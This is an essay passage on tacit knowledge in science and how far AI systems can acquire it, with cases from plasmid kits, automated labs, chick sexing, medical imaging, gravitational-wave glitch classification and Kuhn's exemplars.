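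A kit's instruction sheet is usually short because the makers do the difficult part themselves. Such a sheet doesn't explain how to do that part, so a model can't learn it from the sheet.

### From craft to kit

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their main chromosome, and biologists use plasmids to store and copy genes. Extracting them is called a plasmid prep, and Birnboim and Doly published a quick method for it in 1979. An alkaline solution bursts the bacteria and separates the two strands of all their DNA. When the user neutralises the solution, the plasmid's strands rejoin easily because they are linked like two rings of a chain. The much longer chromosome tangles with the cell's proteins, and a centrifuge removes it. The plasmids may not return to their original form if the bacteria stay in the alkali too long, and shaking the tube breaks the chromosome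 into pieces that end up among the plasmids.

Before anyone can sell such a method, its users have to make it reliable. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow described this stage in the development of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) at the company Cetus in the 1980s. In a passage quoted in *Social construction of technical knowledge* (2015), he writes that the concept became an experimental system, which then became a technique.

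A manufacturer can then take over the sensitive steps. For the plasmid prep, it mixes the alkaline solution to the right strength and supplies a small column of silica. DNA sticks to the silica in a salty solution and comes off in a nearly salt-free one, so users no longer need the solvents that older methods relied on. Some firms add a dye that turns blue when the cells burst and colourless when the neutralising solution has mixed in completely. The user no longer has to judge whether she has mixed enough, because she can look for streaks of blue. The manufacturer then writes instructions for what remains, such as how much to add and how long to spin the tube. (Similarly, someone who buys a finished TEA laser never has to find out where the capacitor goes.)

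### Nine colleagues with nine methods

The sociologists Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch studied the plasmid prep when this process was only partly complete. For *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique* (1992), they spent time in genetic engineering laboratories and interviewed the scientists. Manuals already gave the correct sequence of steps, and suppliers had begun selling kits. Senior scientists considered the prep a chore and gave it to juniors.

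Even so, each laboratory had its own version of the procedure, according to *The Plasmid Prep by Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch*, a 2020 newsletter essay that quotes the chapter at length. Laboratories differed in their equipment and in what they accepted as a good yield. Those that worked together tended to adopt similar methods.

The head of one laboratory ordered everyone to follow a supplier's protocol exactly, and the results became acceptable. It then came out that one technician had been unknowingly leaving out two steps, getting "superb" results and saving an hour on a three-hour procedure. The rest of the laboratory adopted his version and were still teaching it to newcomers after he left. Unlike the papers that caused the laser builders trouble by omitting important details, this protocol included unnecessary steps.

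Edward, a new postdoctoral researcher, couldn't get the written procedure to work, so he asked his nine colleagues to show him theirs. All nine did it differently, and none could give him a good reason for the differences. He told Jordan and Lynch that he had lost friends by insisting that there must be one. Eventually his preps began to work, although he thought he was doing nothing differently, and he called this a "mystical magical experience". His hands may have become gentler without his noticing, which would make the knowledge somatic. Or he may have stopped making a mistake he had never identified, which a colleague timing his steps could perhaps have found.

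The scientists all said that the standard steps should work every time, but also that every laboratory had its superstitions. Some would use only certain beakers, or sterilised equipment that was already sterile. One laboratory turned off the overhead lights whenever its members handled DNA. That habit may once have had a purpose, since light can damage DNA mixed with a dye that older methods used. People who inherit a habit can't easily tell whether it is necessary. The technician's two steps looked necessary until somebody accidentally left them out.

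Jordan and Lynch concluded that the idea of a black box was doubtful, because a technique that everyone called standard varied so much in practice. Their conclusion seems to go a little too far, since Edward's colleagues could all get plasmids. A technique can be a black box for the people who use its product, even if those who perform it have to work things out for themselves.

In *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, Lynch (2002) notes that biologists know protocols don't describe exactly what people do. Besides the published manuals, particular laboratories and technicians have their own hand-written variants. He describes how defence lawyers cross-examine forensic technicians about the difference between the protocol and what they did. He argues that administrators treat protocols and paper trails as stand-ins for the actual practice.

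A model trained on text has only written substitutes for the technique. If it read thousands of laboratories' versions of a preparation protocol along with their yields, it might infer which steps can be skipped without lowering the yield. It would then have learned from text something that no single technician knew. But few people publish their handwritten changes to a protocol, and even fewer record the yields with them.

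### Where the rest of the knowledge goes

Commercial kits have since made the prep much more uniform, but labs still have their own versions. The Galloway Lab at MIT says its protocol is adapted from the one "provided in the box". The Salis Lab's *Plasmid Extraction* gives the protocol its members use with another company's kit and refers them to the manual for variations. It also includes details specific to the lab, such as which fridge holds one of the solutions.

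The kits have mainly moved knowledge from the user to the manufacturer. The user no longer has to know how strong the alkali should be or how to prepare silica so that DNA sticks to it. Somebody at the manufacturer does, and must also know how to make every batch behave the same. Some of this knowledge is in the company's internal documents, and some is probably tacit even within the company, known to the people who run the production line. Manufacturers also keep the composition of some solutions secret, which makes it relational tacit knowledge for everybody outside. So black-boxing a technique doesn't necessarily put the knowledge behind it into any text that a model could read.

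Sometimes the supplier does all the skilled work. Collins, Shrager and colleagues (2023), in *Hypernormal science and its significance*, quote a diary that the computer scientist Jeff Shrager kept while retraining as a molecular biologist. He ordered two primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of the gene a PCR should copy. They arrived by courier a couple of days later in vials that looked empty, and he only had to add water and stir. Shrager needed to know almost nothing about making primers, so a model trained on text could have learned as much as he needed.

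Black-boxing can also affect what scientists write. People who buy their solutions have no reason to describe how to mix them, so recent papers may contain less about a technique than old ones do. The details are still in older manuals, and a language model's training text may well include chapters that today's students skip. The model could then describe a 1985 plasmid prep more fully than most people who do one now could, but only the parts that were written down.

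### When the kit fails

A user who stays within a kit's range can get by without the supplier's knowledge, but she may need some of it when something goes wrong. For example, kits often come with a concentrated washing solution that the user has to dilute with alcohol before first use. If she forgets, the wash carries the DNA off the column and she ends up with no plasmid. The instructions include the dilution, but she can't learn from them that this is the step she missed. Someone who knows why DNA sticks to the column's silica has a good chance of guessing the mistake, because she knows the DNA must stay bound during the wash.

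The same happens if she uses the kit for something its makers didn't intend. A kit designed for small plasmids in ordinary laboratory bacteria may give poor results with a very large plasmid, or with a species whose cell walls don't burst in the usual solution. To adapt it, she has to know which features of the procedure matter and which are just for convenience. Before there were kits, everyone who did the prep had to learn some of this. Now she may have to ask a retired colleague, the company's support staff or a specialist at her institute. Plasmids "only get noticed when something goes wrong", according to the Sainsbury Laboratory's *Community Spirit*. The laboratory, a plant science institute in Norwich, set up a team more than ten years ago that designs plasmids for its biologists and sorts out their problems.

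A language model can help with a failed prep by applying the chemistry of silica, which textbooks explain. Its training text is less likely to mention that a particular batch of columns was faulty, or that users of one kit keep making the same mistake. Support staff hear about such problems regularly, but companies don't usually publish their support records.

Scientists often don't need to know why an experiment failed. Collins and colleagues cite a comparison by the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who found that high-energy physicists analyse each part of a failed experiment until they understand the cause, while molecular biologists tend to vary the procedure until something works, without questioning the concepts behind it. The biologist who threw out all her PCR reagents at once did much the same. This is sensible when reagents are cheap and a supplier guarantees them, but it produces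 little text about why experiments fail.

### Hypernormal science

Collins and colleagues think that some parts of molecular biology are easy to black-box because biologists there disagree about almost nothing that affects their daily work. They call such areas hypernormal, extending "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for research within an accepted framework. In their account, a field first agrees on its concepts, then on which kinds of experiment bear on them and what apparatus to use. Its specialists develop a common language, which lets people with different skills work together. Most science stops at this stage, but in a hypernormal area everyone also shares the practical skills, so anyone can do anyone else's job after a short introduction.

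Companies can then hire people with the standard training and sell their work to laboratories. Managers can divide the work into small tasks for people with no scientific training, and engineers can build machines to do some of those tasks. Collins and colleagues insist that somebody has to make the relevant tacit knowledge explicit before engineers can build these machines. They also warn that when such machines succeed, all of science looks ready for computers to take over, when only some areas are.

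Their evidence consists mainly of people who learned quickly. Shrager had taken only a few science classes when he began studying textbooks on his commuter train. After about a year as a half-time volunteer, he joined a Stanford laboratory full-time in 2000, and it took him a year to learn most of what he needed for a publishable experiment. He and his colleagues relied on a manual with protocols so complete that he compared it to *The Joy of Cooking*. The laboratory next door had a copy of the manual, but losing his own notebook would have been a disaster, because nobody else could say what was in his hundreds of badly labelled tubes. Critics of his published experiment questioned his choice of lighting for the bacteria but accepted his measurements without question. Shannon Conley, a humanities researcher, was getting good PCR results within days.

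Two learners don't prove much, and both co-wrote the paper, but the Human Genome Project gives some support on a larger scale. The British team first planned to have seventeen groups of ten, each doing the whole job. This didn't work very well, and the team later broke the work into small tasks. John Sulston, who led the British effort, recruited people without academic qualifications on the basis of their school record, an interview and a pipetting test. Everything else could be taught on the job or left to machines. The novices who later struggled with pipettes suggest that he was right to test for that skill.

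Edward's nine colleagues seem to be a problem for this account, because they worked in molecular biology but agreed on no single procedure. This may be partly because they worked ten years before Shrager, when fewer people used kits. But they did agree on the result they wanted, and a quick test would show whether they had it, so perhaps agreeing on the result matters more than agreeing on the steps.

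Biologists sometimes disagree about results too. A microarray measures the activity of some 10,000 genes at once, in units that vary from one measurement to the next. *Concerns regarding the deterioration of objectivity in molecular biology* (2018) argues that the standard methods for making measurements from different microarrays comparable rest on assumptions nobody can test. This suggests that biologists may have settled how to handle a sample but not how to interpret the data. One critical paper doesn't show that the field is in turmoil, however, and Collins and colleagues make their claim only about particular areas of molecular biology.

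Collins and Thorne say machines could make real contributions to research in a hypernormal science. They compare such a science to a game with fixed rules, which a machine can practise far more than any person can. In their view, such research still involves tacit knowledge, but much of the work consists of mimeomorphic actions, which people or machines can reproduce by repeating the same movements.

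### GPT-5 and the glowing protein

Laboratories run by software provide a test. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had improved a recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, in which biologists break bacteria open and mix the extract with DNA and some thirty other ingredients to make a protein without living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the model chose mixtures for Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. Robots mixed and incubated them, and software returned the results to GPT-5, which chose the next batch. Over six months and six rounds, it designed 480 plates with room for 78 mixtures each.

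The target was a protein that glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from the brightness. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with the previous record of $698, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. The yield also rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. The figures for the older recipe come from Olsen's publication, not from a fresh run on Ginkgo's equipment, and laboratories can differ in ways that nobody has written down.

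Smith and colleagues are open about how much people did:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the mixtures and interpreting the results | GPT-5, with some human guidance |
| Rejecting designs the machines could not run | Software written by Ginkgo staff |
| Writing the machines' protocols | Ginkgo staff |
| Dispensing, incubating and measuring | Robots |
| Making the extract, stock solutions and protein standards | Ginkgo staff |
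| Producing plasmid DNA in bulk | Another company |
| Loading and unloading the machines | Ginkgo staff |
| Retesting the best mixtures in small tubes | Ginkgo staff, by hand |

The paper credits eight people just for preparing the extract. Edward had lost his friends over the plasmid prep, which Ginkgo now ordered from a supplier.

In the first round, repeats of the same mixture often differed by more than 40 per cent. GPT-5 could identify this problem from the measurements and pointed it out in its notes, but people had to find out how the liquids were behaving. The staff tested the solutions by hand, diluted some so that the dispenser could handle them accurately, and changed others that were leaving solid particles. The typical difference fell to 17 per cent.

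It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before the third-to-last round, the staff improved the extract and changed the plasmid, and also gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and Olsen's paper. Performance then jumped, and nobody can tell which change was responsible. Smith and colleagues also don't report a comparison with an ordinary optimisation program working on the same plates.

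The costs suggest that the staff also fixed the quantities that saved the most per litre. Extract and DNA made up over 90 per cent of the cost of Olsen's recipe. From the published figures, the new mixture costs about $390 less per litre than the old one. Cheaper reagents account for only about $65 of that, and the rest comes from using less extract and DNA. The standard workflow put the same amounts of both into every well, so people seem to have chosen those amounts, while GPT-5 looked for mixtures that still made plenty of protein with them.

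The model did contribute some biochemistry. Before it had Olsen's paper, it proposed several cheap ingredients that turned out to be important in Olsen's recipe. This looks like good use of what textbooks and papers state, since the chemistry of these ingredients is well known. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, one because a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. But the checking software had already rejected designs that broke its rules, and the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed to allow for those rejections. The software was there to prevent what OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which the robots can't carry out.

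Someone who follows the recipe without understanding it may not get the same results with other equipment or other proteins. The record yield came from the small tubes, and the same mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it. When the team used another of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six showed up on a gel. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory work involves "practical details that need experienced operators". Everyone who wrote the paper works or used to work for one of the two companies, which also paid for the research, so an independent replication would be welcome.

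### How much further automation goes

AI systems can also write the protocols that the machines run. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) describes ProtoPilot, which takes a request in ordinary language, plans the procedure and generates the workflow for the machines. Its developers tried it on routine tasks such as starting bacterial cultures and diluting a sample in stages, and report stable results that they could check by measurement. These tasks are among the most standardised in biology, so success on them fits what Collins and colleagues would expect.

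Other systems are designed to reduce the work of setting up equipment. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) says that scientists using existing platforms still have to configure instruments and formulate procedures. Its solution is to design the model, experiments and instruments together. This may well work, but engineers then have to put more of their knowledge into the laboratory before the model starts. A review of the field, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), says that language models "inherit rather than replace" the engineering that automated laboratories need.

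So far, the evidence agrees with Collins's claim that automation follows where scientists have settled their procedures and made them explicit. But this is a weak test of the claim, because people mostly try to automate settled procedures. Cell-free synthesis also produced a protein whose brightness shows how much of it there is, an advantage that has little to do with consensus about procedure. This let GPT-5 try thousands of mixtures without anyone having to judge whether each result was good.

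In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, announced that it had made about forty new materials in seventeen days. The lab used robots, recipes that software had extracted from the literature, and machine learning to interpret X-ray patterns. The following year, a group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined the patterns and argued that none of the materials was new. In their view, the software had misread many of the patterns, and some of the supposed discoveries were known compounds with their atoms arranged less regularly than predicted. They objected mainly to the analysis rather than to the robots' weighing and heating, and thought a trained crystallographer would have seen from the patterns that something was wrong.

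## Trained perception and what supervised learning has captured

The crystallographer who would have noticed that A-Lab's X-ray patterns were wrong has what Polanyi called connoisseurship, a trained ability to recognise or grade things by how they look, taste or feel. Wine tasters have it, as do doctors who diagnose from images. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. The radiologist describes the images in technical language, but the student sees only the heart and ribs and a few blotches between them, and half suspects the experts of making things up. After some weeks of listening and looking at new cases, he stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs. Eventually he can pick out scars and signs of infection, and most of the radiologist's remarks make sense to him.

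Polanyi held that people can pass on connoisseurship only by example. A radiologist attends to the disease while relying on many small features of the picture, and Polanyi thought she could not list them all or say how she combines them. Her technical terms don't help a beginner much, because he learns what they mean by seeing what she applies them to. But Polanyi also thought connoisseurship survived in science only where nobody had managed to replace it with a measurable grading. So when an expert can't explain what she sees, it may be impossible to explain, or it may just not have been analysed yet.

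### Sorting day-old chicks

Egg producers want to get rid of male chicks before spending money on feed. A professional sexer squeezes open the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel," said one sexer, whose remark *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, from The Last Word on Nothing, repeats from Horsey.

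The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at a published set of pictures of chicks' vents on and off for almost twenty years without finding the difference between the sexes. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), he and Margaret Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million chicks in fifty years, and had him circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead in the vent bulges outwards in males and is pointed or flat in females. Carlson agreed with their sketch of the difference.

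They then had 36 students and staff who knew nothing about chicks sort 18 of the pictures, half of them male. About half of the participants then spent a minute reading a sheet with directions for finding the bead and a comparison of the male's bead to a ball or a watermelon. Everyone then sorted the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals sorted them too. Because the pictures overrepresented rare types, Biederman and Shiffrar also estimated how each group would do with the mix of types found in real flocks.

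| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Estimate for a real flock's mix of types |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The people who got no instruction did slightly worse the second time, falling from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. The instructed novices also began to miss the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

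A large part of a skill that supposedly could not be put into words fit on one sheet of paper, but reading it for a minute did not make anyone better at the job than a professional. The novices had learned nothing about handling a chick. The five professionals reported that their best accuracy on live birds averaged 99.4 per cent at 960 birds an hour, which is believable because hatcheries paid them by the number they got right. They were used to pressing on the bead to see how its shape changed, and most of them had reservations about judging from black-and-white pictures. None of them remembered seeing a diagram like the one on the sheet during training, although some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

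In Collins's terms, this part of the skill was relational tacit knowledge, since nothing prevented anyone from stating it. The rest may be harder to state. The professionals said they had reached 95 per cent accuracy in about two and a half months but had taken years to learn the rarest types. The simple difference in shape isn't visible in these types, so Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that people recognise them by remembering similar birds.

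### Learning from verdicts

Trainee sexers sorted live birds, and experts checked the results. Supervised learning trains a neural network in much the same way. Suppose engineers have ten thousand photographs of beads and Carlson's verdict on each one, which they call its label. They give the network a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and it calculates a probability for each sex. If it gives "male" a probability of 0.3 and Carlson said "male", the error is −log 0.3, or about 1.2, the same formula used in predicting the next word. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce this error and goes through all the photographs many times. If the probability of "male" for that photograph rises to 0.9, the error falls to about 0.1. The engineers then test the network on photographs it has not seen.

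Carlson has to supply the right answers, whereas a model learning to predict the next word gets them from the text itself, but he doesn't have to explain them. If the bead's shape distinguishes the photographs he called male, the network can learn to respond to that shape even if neither he nor the engineers ever mention it. Kuhn thought science students learn in a somewhat similar way to see which problems are alike. Polanyi was therefore right that examples can convey what an expert can't say, but the master and apprentice don't have to be in the same room.

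A label can also come from a direct check instead of an expert's judgment. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they sometimes cut it open to look at its sex organs. A network trained on such labels could in principle become more accurate than the sexers.

### Breast screening

Developers usually train mammogram-reading software on old scans for which biopsies or later examinations have established whether the woman had cancer. The best evidence on how well such software works in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancers.

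*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the software passed. The trial did not show that the software reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a sizeable reduction and a small increase.

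Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with the software and 73.8 per cent without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, which would have raised it to about 78 per cent even if interval cancers had been equally common in both groups. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, so higher sensitivity isn't purely a benefit.

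*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&Health, 2026) reports that earlier analyses of the trial found a 29 per cent increase in cancers detected and a 44 per cent reduction in the radiologists' reading. MASAI tested radiologists assisted by software, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone. But if the software could not recognise signs of cancer, the radiologists could hardly have skipped so many second readings without an evident increase in missed cancers. The software seems to have acquired a useful part of what Polanyi's student was learning to see.

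### Reading sex from the retina

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. This means that, given randomly chosen photographs of one man and one woman, the network gives the man's a higher score for "male" 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that the network was trained on about 1.8 million photographs and that eye doctors can't tell sex from such photographs better than chance. The training labels came from patients' records, so the network could learn the difference without a doctor having to see it.

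Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated this result, so it was unclear how far to trust it. Later studies confirmed that the retina carries information about sex, although their networks generally predicted it less well. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used about 176,000 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and got an AUC of 0.93. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got only 0.80 with a more varied group of patients at an eye clinic.

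Researchers have since described part of the difference. Women's retinal photographs tend to show more green and blue, a more oval disc where the optic nerve enters, and one artery running closer to the centre of sharp vision. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters in elementary school* reports that a simple statistical formula using features like these reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. This suggests that the networks also use something nobody has described yet, although the result isn't directly comparable with their scores because the people were different.

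The networks may be using features that humans could learn to see. Eye doctors have no reason to guess a patient's sex from the retina, so they have never spent years practicing it with someone correcting them. The novices and even Biederman did badly with the chicks until they knew where to look, and doctors might also improve with a one-page guide to the oval disc and the position of the artery.

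### Volunteers and a network sort detector noise

Physicists face a similar visual task when they look for gravitational waves. The two American detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) are so sensitive that they also pick up glitches, short bursts of noise from the equipment or its surroundings. Between 2015 and early 2020, software flagged more than 1.4 million glitches, compared with roughly a hundred gravitational-wave events. Physicists turn each glitch into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong the signal is at each frequency over time. Many spectrograms have recognisable shapes, with names such as Koi Fish, Blip and Whistle. Sorting glitches by shape helps physicists find a common cause and sometimes remove it.

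*Gravity Spy* (Zevin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which members of the public and a neural network do this sorting together. Experts first labelled about a thousand glitches and trained a rough version of the network on them, then corrected its guesses to build a training set of about 7,700. The network trained on this set agreed with the labels on 97.1 per cent of test images.

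Volunteers learn in largely the same way, from examples and corrections. A beginner chooses between only two classes, and when she sorts an image that an expert has already labelled, the website shows her whether her answer matches the expert's. If she does well, she moves on to more classes and to images the network classifies with less confidence. In an experiment, volunteers who went through these stages were more accurate than those who started with all the classes. By 2023 volunteers had made more than 7.4 million classifications, although half of the volunteers had left after making at most two.

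Some volunteers also discover new classes. Volunteers and LIGO scientists independently noticed the same unfamiliar shape, which the volunteers called Crown and the scientists Fast Scattering. Networks trained on either group's examples gave comparable results. This is good evidence that the volunteers had learned to see what the professionals saw, even though most of them had no training in physics. (Physicists also use a related classifier, which *GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026) describes, when they check whether a possible detection is real.)

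A comparison for Virgo, a detector in Italy, gives a rough idea of how much of this skill someone could write down as rules. *Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) tests several programs on seven classes of glitch. One is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person could in principle follow, about six measurements including the glitch's duration and main frequency. It agreed with the labels 90.3 per cent of the time. The best program using the same measurements, which combines many trees, reached 93.0 per cent, and a network that learned from the spectrograms themselves reached 97.5 per cent. So explicit rules capture much of the skill here, as they did with the chicks, but the spectrograms contain useful information that the six measurements leave out. The comparison slightly favours the network, because the labels came originally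 from Gravity Spy's network, which also learned from pictures.

### Instructions and fifteen examples

Astronomers looking for exploding stars use software to subtract an older image of the sky from a new one. Anything left over may be a real change, but often it is an artefact caused by something like a cosmic ray hitting the camera or a slight misalignment of the images. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model from Google that accepts images as well as text, to distinguish real changes from artefacts. They didn't train it further. For each of three telescopes, they put written instructions and 15 sets of images into its prompt.

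The instructions state much of what an experienced astronomer looks for. A real source should be round and about five to ten pixels across. It can't be darker than the background in the new or the old image, though it can be darker in the subtracted one. A source that is half white and half black after subtraction, like a yin-yang symbol, comes from misaligned images. Each of the 15 examples also came with an expert's explanation of the verdict.

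Gemini's accuracy was between 91.9 and 94.1 per cent, depending on the telescope. Networks trained on large labelled collections commonly exceed 98 per cent. For MeerLICHT, one of the telescopes, Gemini found nearly all the real sources, but about one in eight of the candidates it classified as real was an artefact. Using 12 examples instead of 15 lowered its accuracy by about half a percentage point, and using only three lowered it by nearly seven. Six months later, the researchers repeated the MeerLICHT test with new sets of examples, and an updated version of the model scored 96.2 per cent.

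Twelve astronomers rated how well Gemini's explanations matched 200 of the MeerLICHT images, and the average score was above 4 out of 5. These ratings don't show that the stated reasons determined Gemini's answers, since a model can generate a good explanation for an answer it produced in some other way.

This is almost the opposite of supervised learning, in which experts give thousands of verdicts and no reasons. The astronomers gave Gemini 15 verdicts with reasons, and a page of rules. As in Biederman and Shiffrar's study, a few written hints conveyed much of a perceptual skill to a learner that could already see. Stoppa and colleagues don't report how Gemini did with the instructions alone, so it's hard to say how much of its performance came from the rules and how much from the pictures. Gemini also wasn't trained only on text. It had learned to interpret images before it received the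 astronomers' description of yin-yang patterns.

### Wrong labels, new instruments and new kinds of noise

A network trained on people's judgements can learn their mistakes. Wu, Zevin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Glitch Classification in Gravity Spy*, acknowledge that some of the project's labels are wrong, because they come from volunteers and an earlier version of the network. For their new classifier, they kept only the 84.5 per cent of glitches whose labels had high confidence scores. This probably removed many errors, but it must also have removed many difficult cases from both the training and test data.

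Occasional labeling errors do less harm than one might expect. When the Virgo group looked at glitches on which their network and the labels disagreed, they judged the label wrong in most cases. A network can be more accurate than its labels if the mistakes are scattered, because no consistent pattern in the pictures leads to them. But if all the experts make the same mistake, the network will learn it, and the test will count the wrong answer as right.

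Accuracy can also fall when the pictures come from somewhere else. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that Korot's retinal network was 86.5 per cent accurate on UK Biobank photographs but 78.6 per cent accurate on photographs from outside that study. Different cameras and different patients may both be partly responsible. Gravity Spy's network had learned only from the glitches of LIGO, whose hardware differs from Virgo's. When the Virgo group inspected the labels the network had given to Virgo's glitches, they could find no clear distinction between several of the classes. A radiologist who changes hospitals also has to get used to new machines, but she is more likely than a network to realise that the pictures look different.

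A network has no label for a kind of noise that appears after its training. The Virgo group tested its network on two hundred glitches of two unfamiliar kinds, hoping it would give them low confidence scores. It did so for only 38 per cent of one kind and 29 per cent of the other, and assigned the rest to classes from its training with high confidence. *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues, 2025) describes a class called Vibration, which volunteers proposed after noticing similar spectrograms. The project's network had mostly classified these glitches as Scattered Light or Scratchy. Of the volunteers' examples from the Louisiana detector, 90 per cent coincided with a recorded thunderstorm.

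The thunderstorms let the researchers check the new class without relying on anyone's visual judgment, as a biopsy does for a mammogram. Many glitches have no known cause, so people who disagree about whether two shapes belong together can only look again or change the classes. The Virgo group merged five of Gravity Spy's classes into one and two others into another before training their network. Someone had to decide which glitches counted as the same kind before the network could learn to sort them. On Collins's account, such standards belong to a community, even if seeing a shape depends on each person's brain.

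### Which records hold this knowledge

Little of this knowledge was ever written down. A model trained only on text could learn from Biederman and Shiffrar's paper that a male chick's bead is round, and from Gravity Spy's website that some noise is called Koi Fish. Those facts would be enough to coach someone who can see the chick or the spectrogram, as the instruction sheet did. But the finer distinctions are in the pictures and the labels people attach to them.

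Supervised learning can recover much of the knowledge where somebody has kept both the examples and their labels. Hospitals keep mammograms and biopsy results because they need them to treat patients, and Gravity Spy's website records every volunteer's choice. Most laboratories keep no such records of everyday judgments. A biologist who thinks a gel looks smeared may throw it away and run another, without photographing the first or noting what was wrong with it. To train a network to judge gels as she does, someone would have to save images of the bad ones and record her verdict on each, though she would not have to explain it.

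## Learning scientific judgment from worked examples

Physics textbooks print solved problems, along with unsolved ones at the end of each chapter for students to try. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called the solved problems exemplars, and he thought students learn much of their scientific judgment from them. If he was right, much of the material for learning that judgment is already in the text that developers use to train language models. But Kuhn also thought students have to do the problems, so a model might read all of them without gaining the same judgment.

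Kuhn explained exemplars in a postscript he wrote in 1969 for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but couldn't solve the problems at the end. Usually they can't set up the equations. Newton's second law is *f* = *ma*, but nobody solves a problem with the law in that form. For a stone that has fallen a distance *s*, it becomes

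*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²,

and for a pendulum of length *l* at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes

*mg* sin θ = −*ml* d²θ/d*t*².

Kuhn called *f* = *ma* a "law-sketch" because its form changes from problem to problem, and for a gyroscope it is hard to recognise at all. A student who is stuck usually makes progress when he sees that his problem is like one he has already solved, because he can then set up the equations in the same way. *Thomas Kuhn*, by a historian who studied under him, says that the most characteristic parts of a science are the least obvious, and that people have to learn them by comparing examples.

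### From a rolling ball to a leaking tank

Scientists also solve new problems by modelling them on old ones, and Kuhn's main example runs from Galileo to the eighteenth century. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb a second slope to the height where it started, however steep either slope is. If one ignores friction and the ball's spin, a ball that falls through a height *h* reaches a speed *v* given by

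*v*² = 2*gh*,

so a ball moving at speed *v* can climb a height of *v*²/(2*g*). Galileo learned to see a pendulum as the same situation. The bob falls along an arc, which one can think of as a chain of very short slopes, and rises to the same height on the other side.

This works for a bob small enough to treat as a point. In a swinging rod, the parts near the pivot would swing faster on their own than the parts near the end, but the rod forces them to move together. Christiaan Huygens wanted to know which point pendulum would swing with the same period as the rod. He imagined the rod as a row of Galileo's point pendulums whose bonds vanished in mid-swing. Each piece would then climb as high as its own speed allowed. The outer pieces would end up higher than they started and the inner ones lower, but their common centre of gravity would return to its starting height.

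Suppose the bonds vanish at the bottom of the swing, when the rod is turning at a rate ω. A piece of mass *mᵢ* at a distance *rᵢ* from the pivot has a speed of ω*rᵢ*, so it climbs ω²*rᵢ*²/(2*g*). If the rod's total mass is *M* and its centre of gravity has fallen by *H*, then

Σ *mᵢ*ω²*rᵢ*²/(2*g*) = *MH*.

If the centre of gravity is a distance *d* from the pivot and the rod started at an angle θ, then *H* = *d*(1 − cos θ), and

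ω² = 2*g*(1 − cos θ) × *Md*/Σ*mᵢrᵢ*².

A point pendulum of length ℓ released from the same angle has ω² = 2*g*(1 − cos θ)/ℓ at the bottom. The two agree if

ℓ = Σ*mᵢrᵢ*²/(*Md*).

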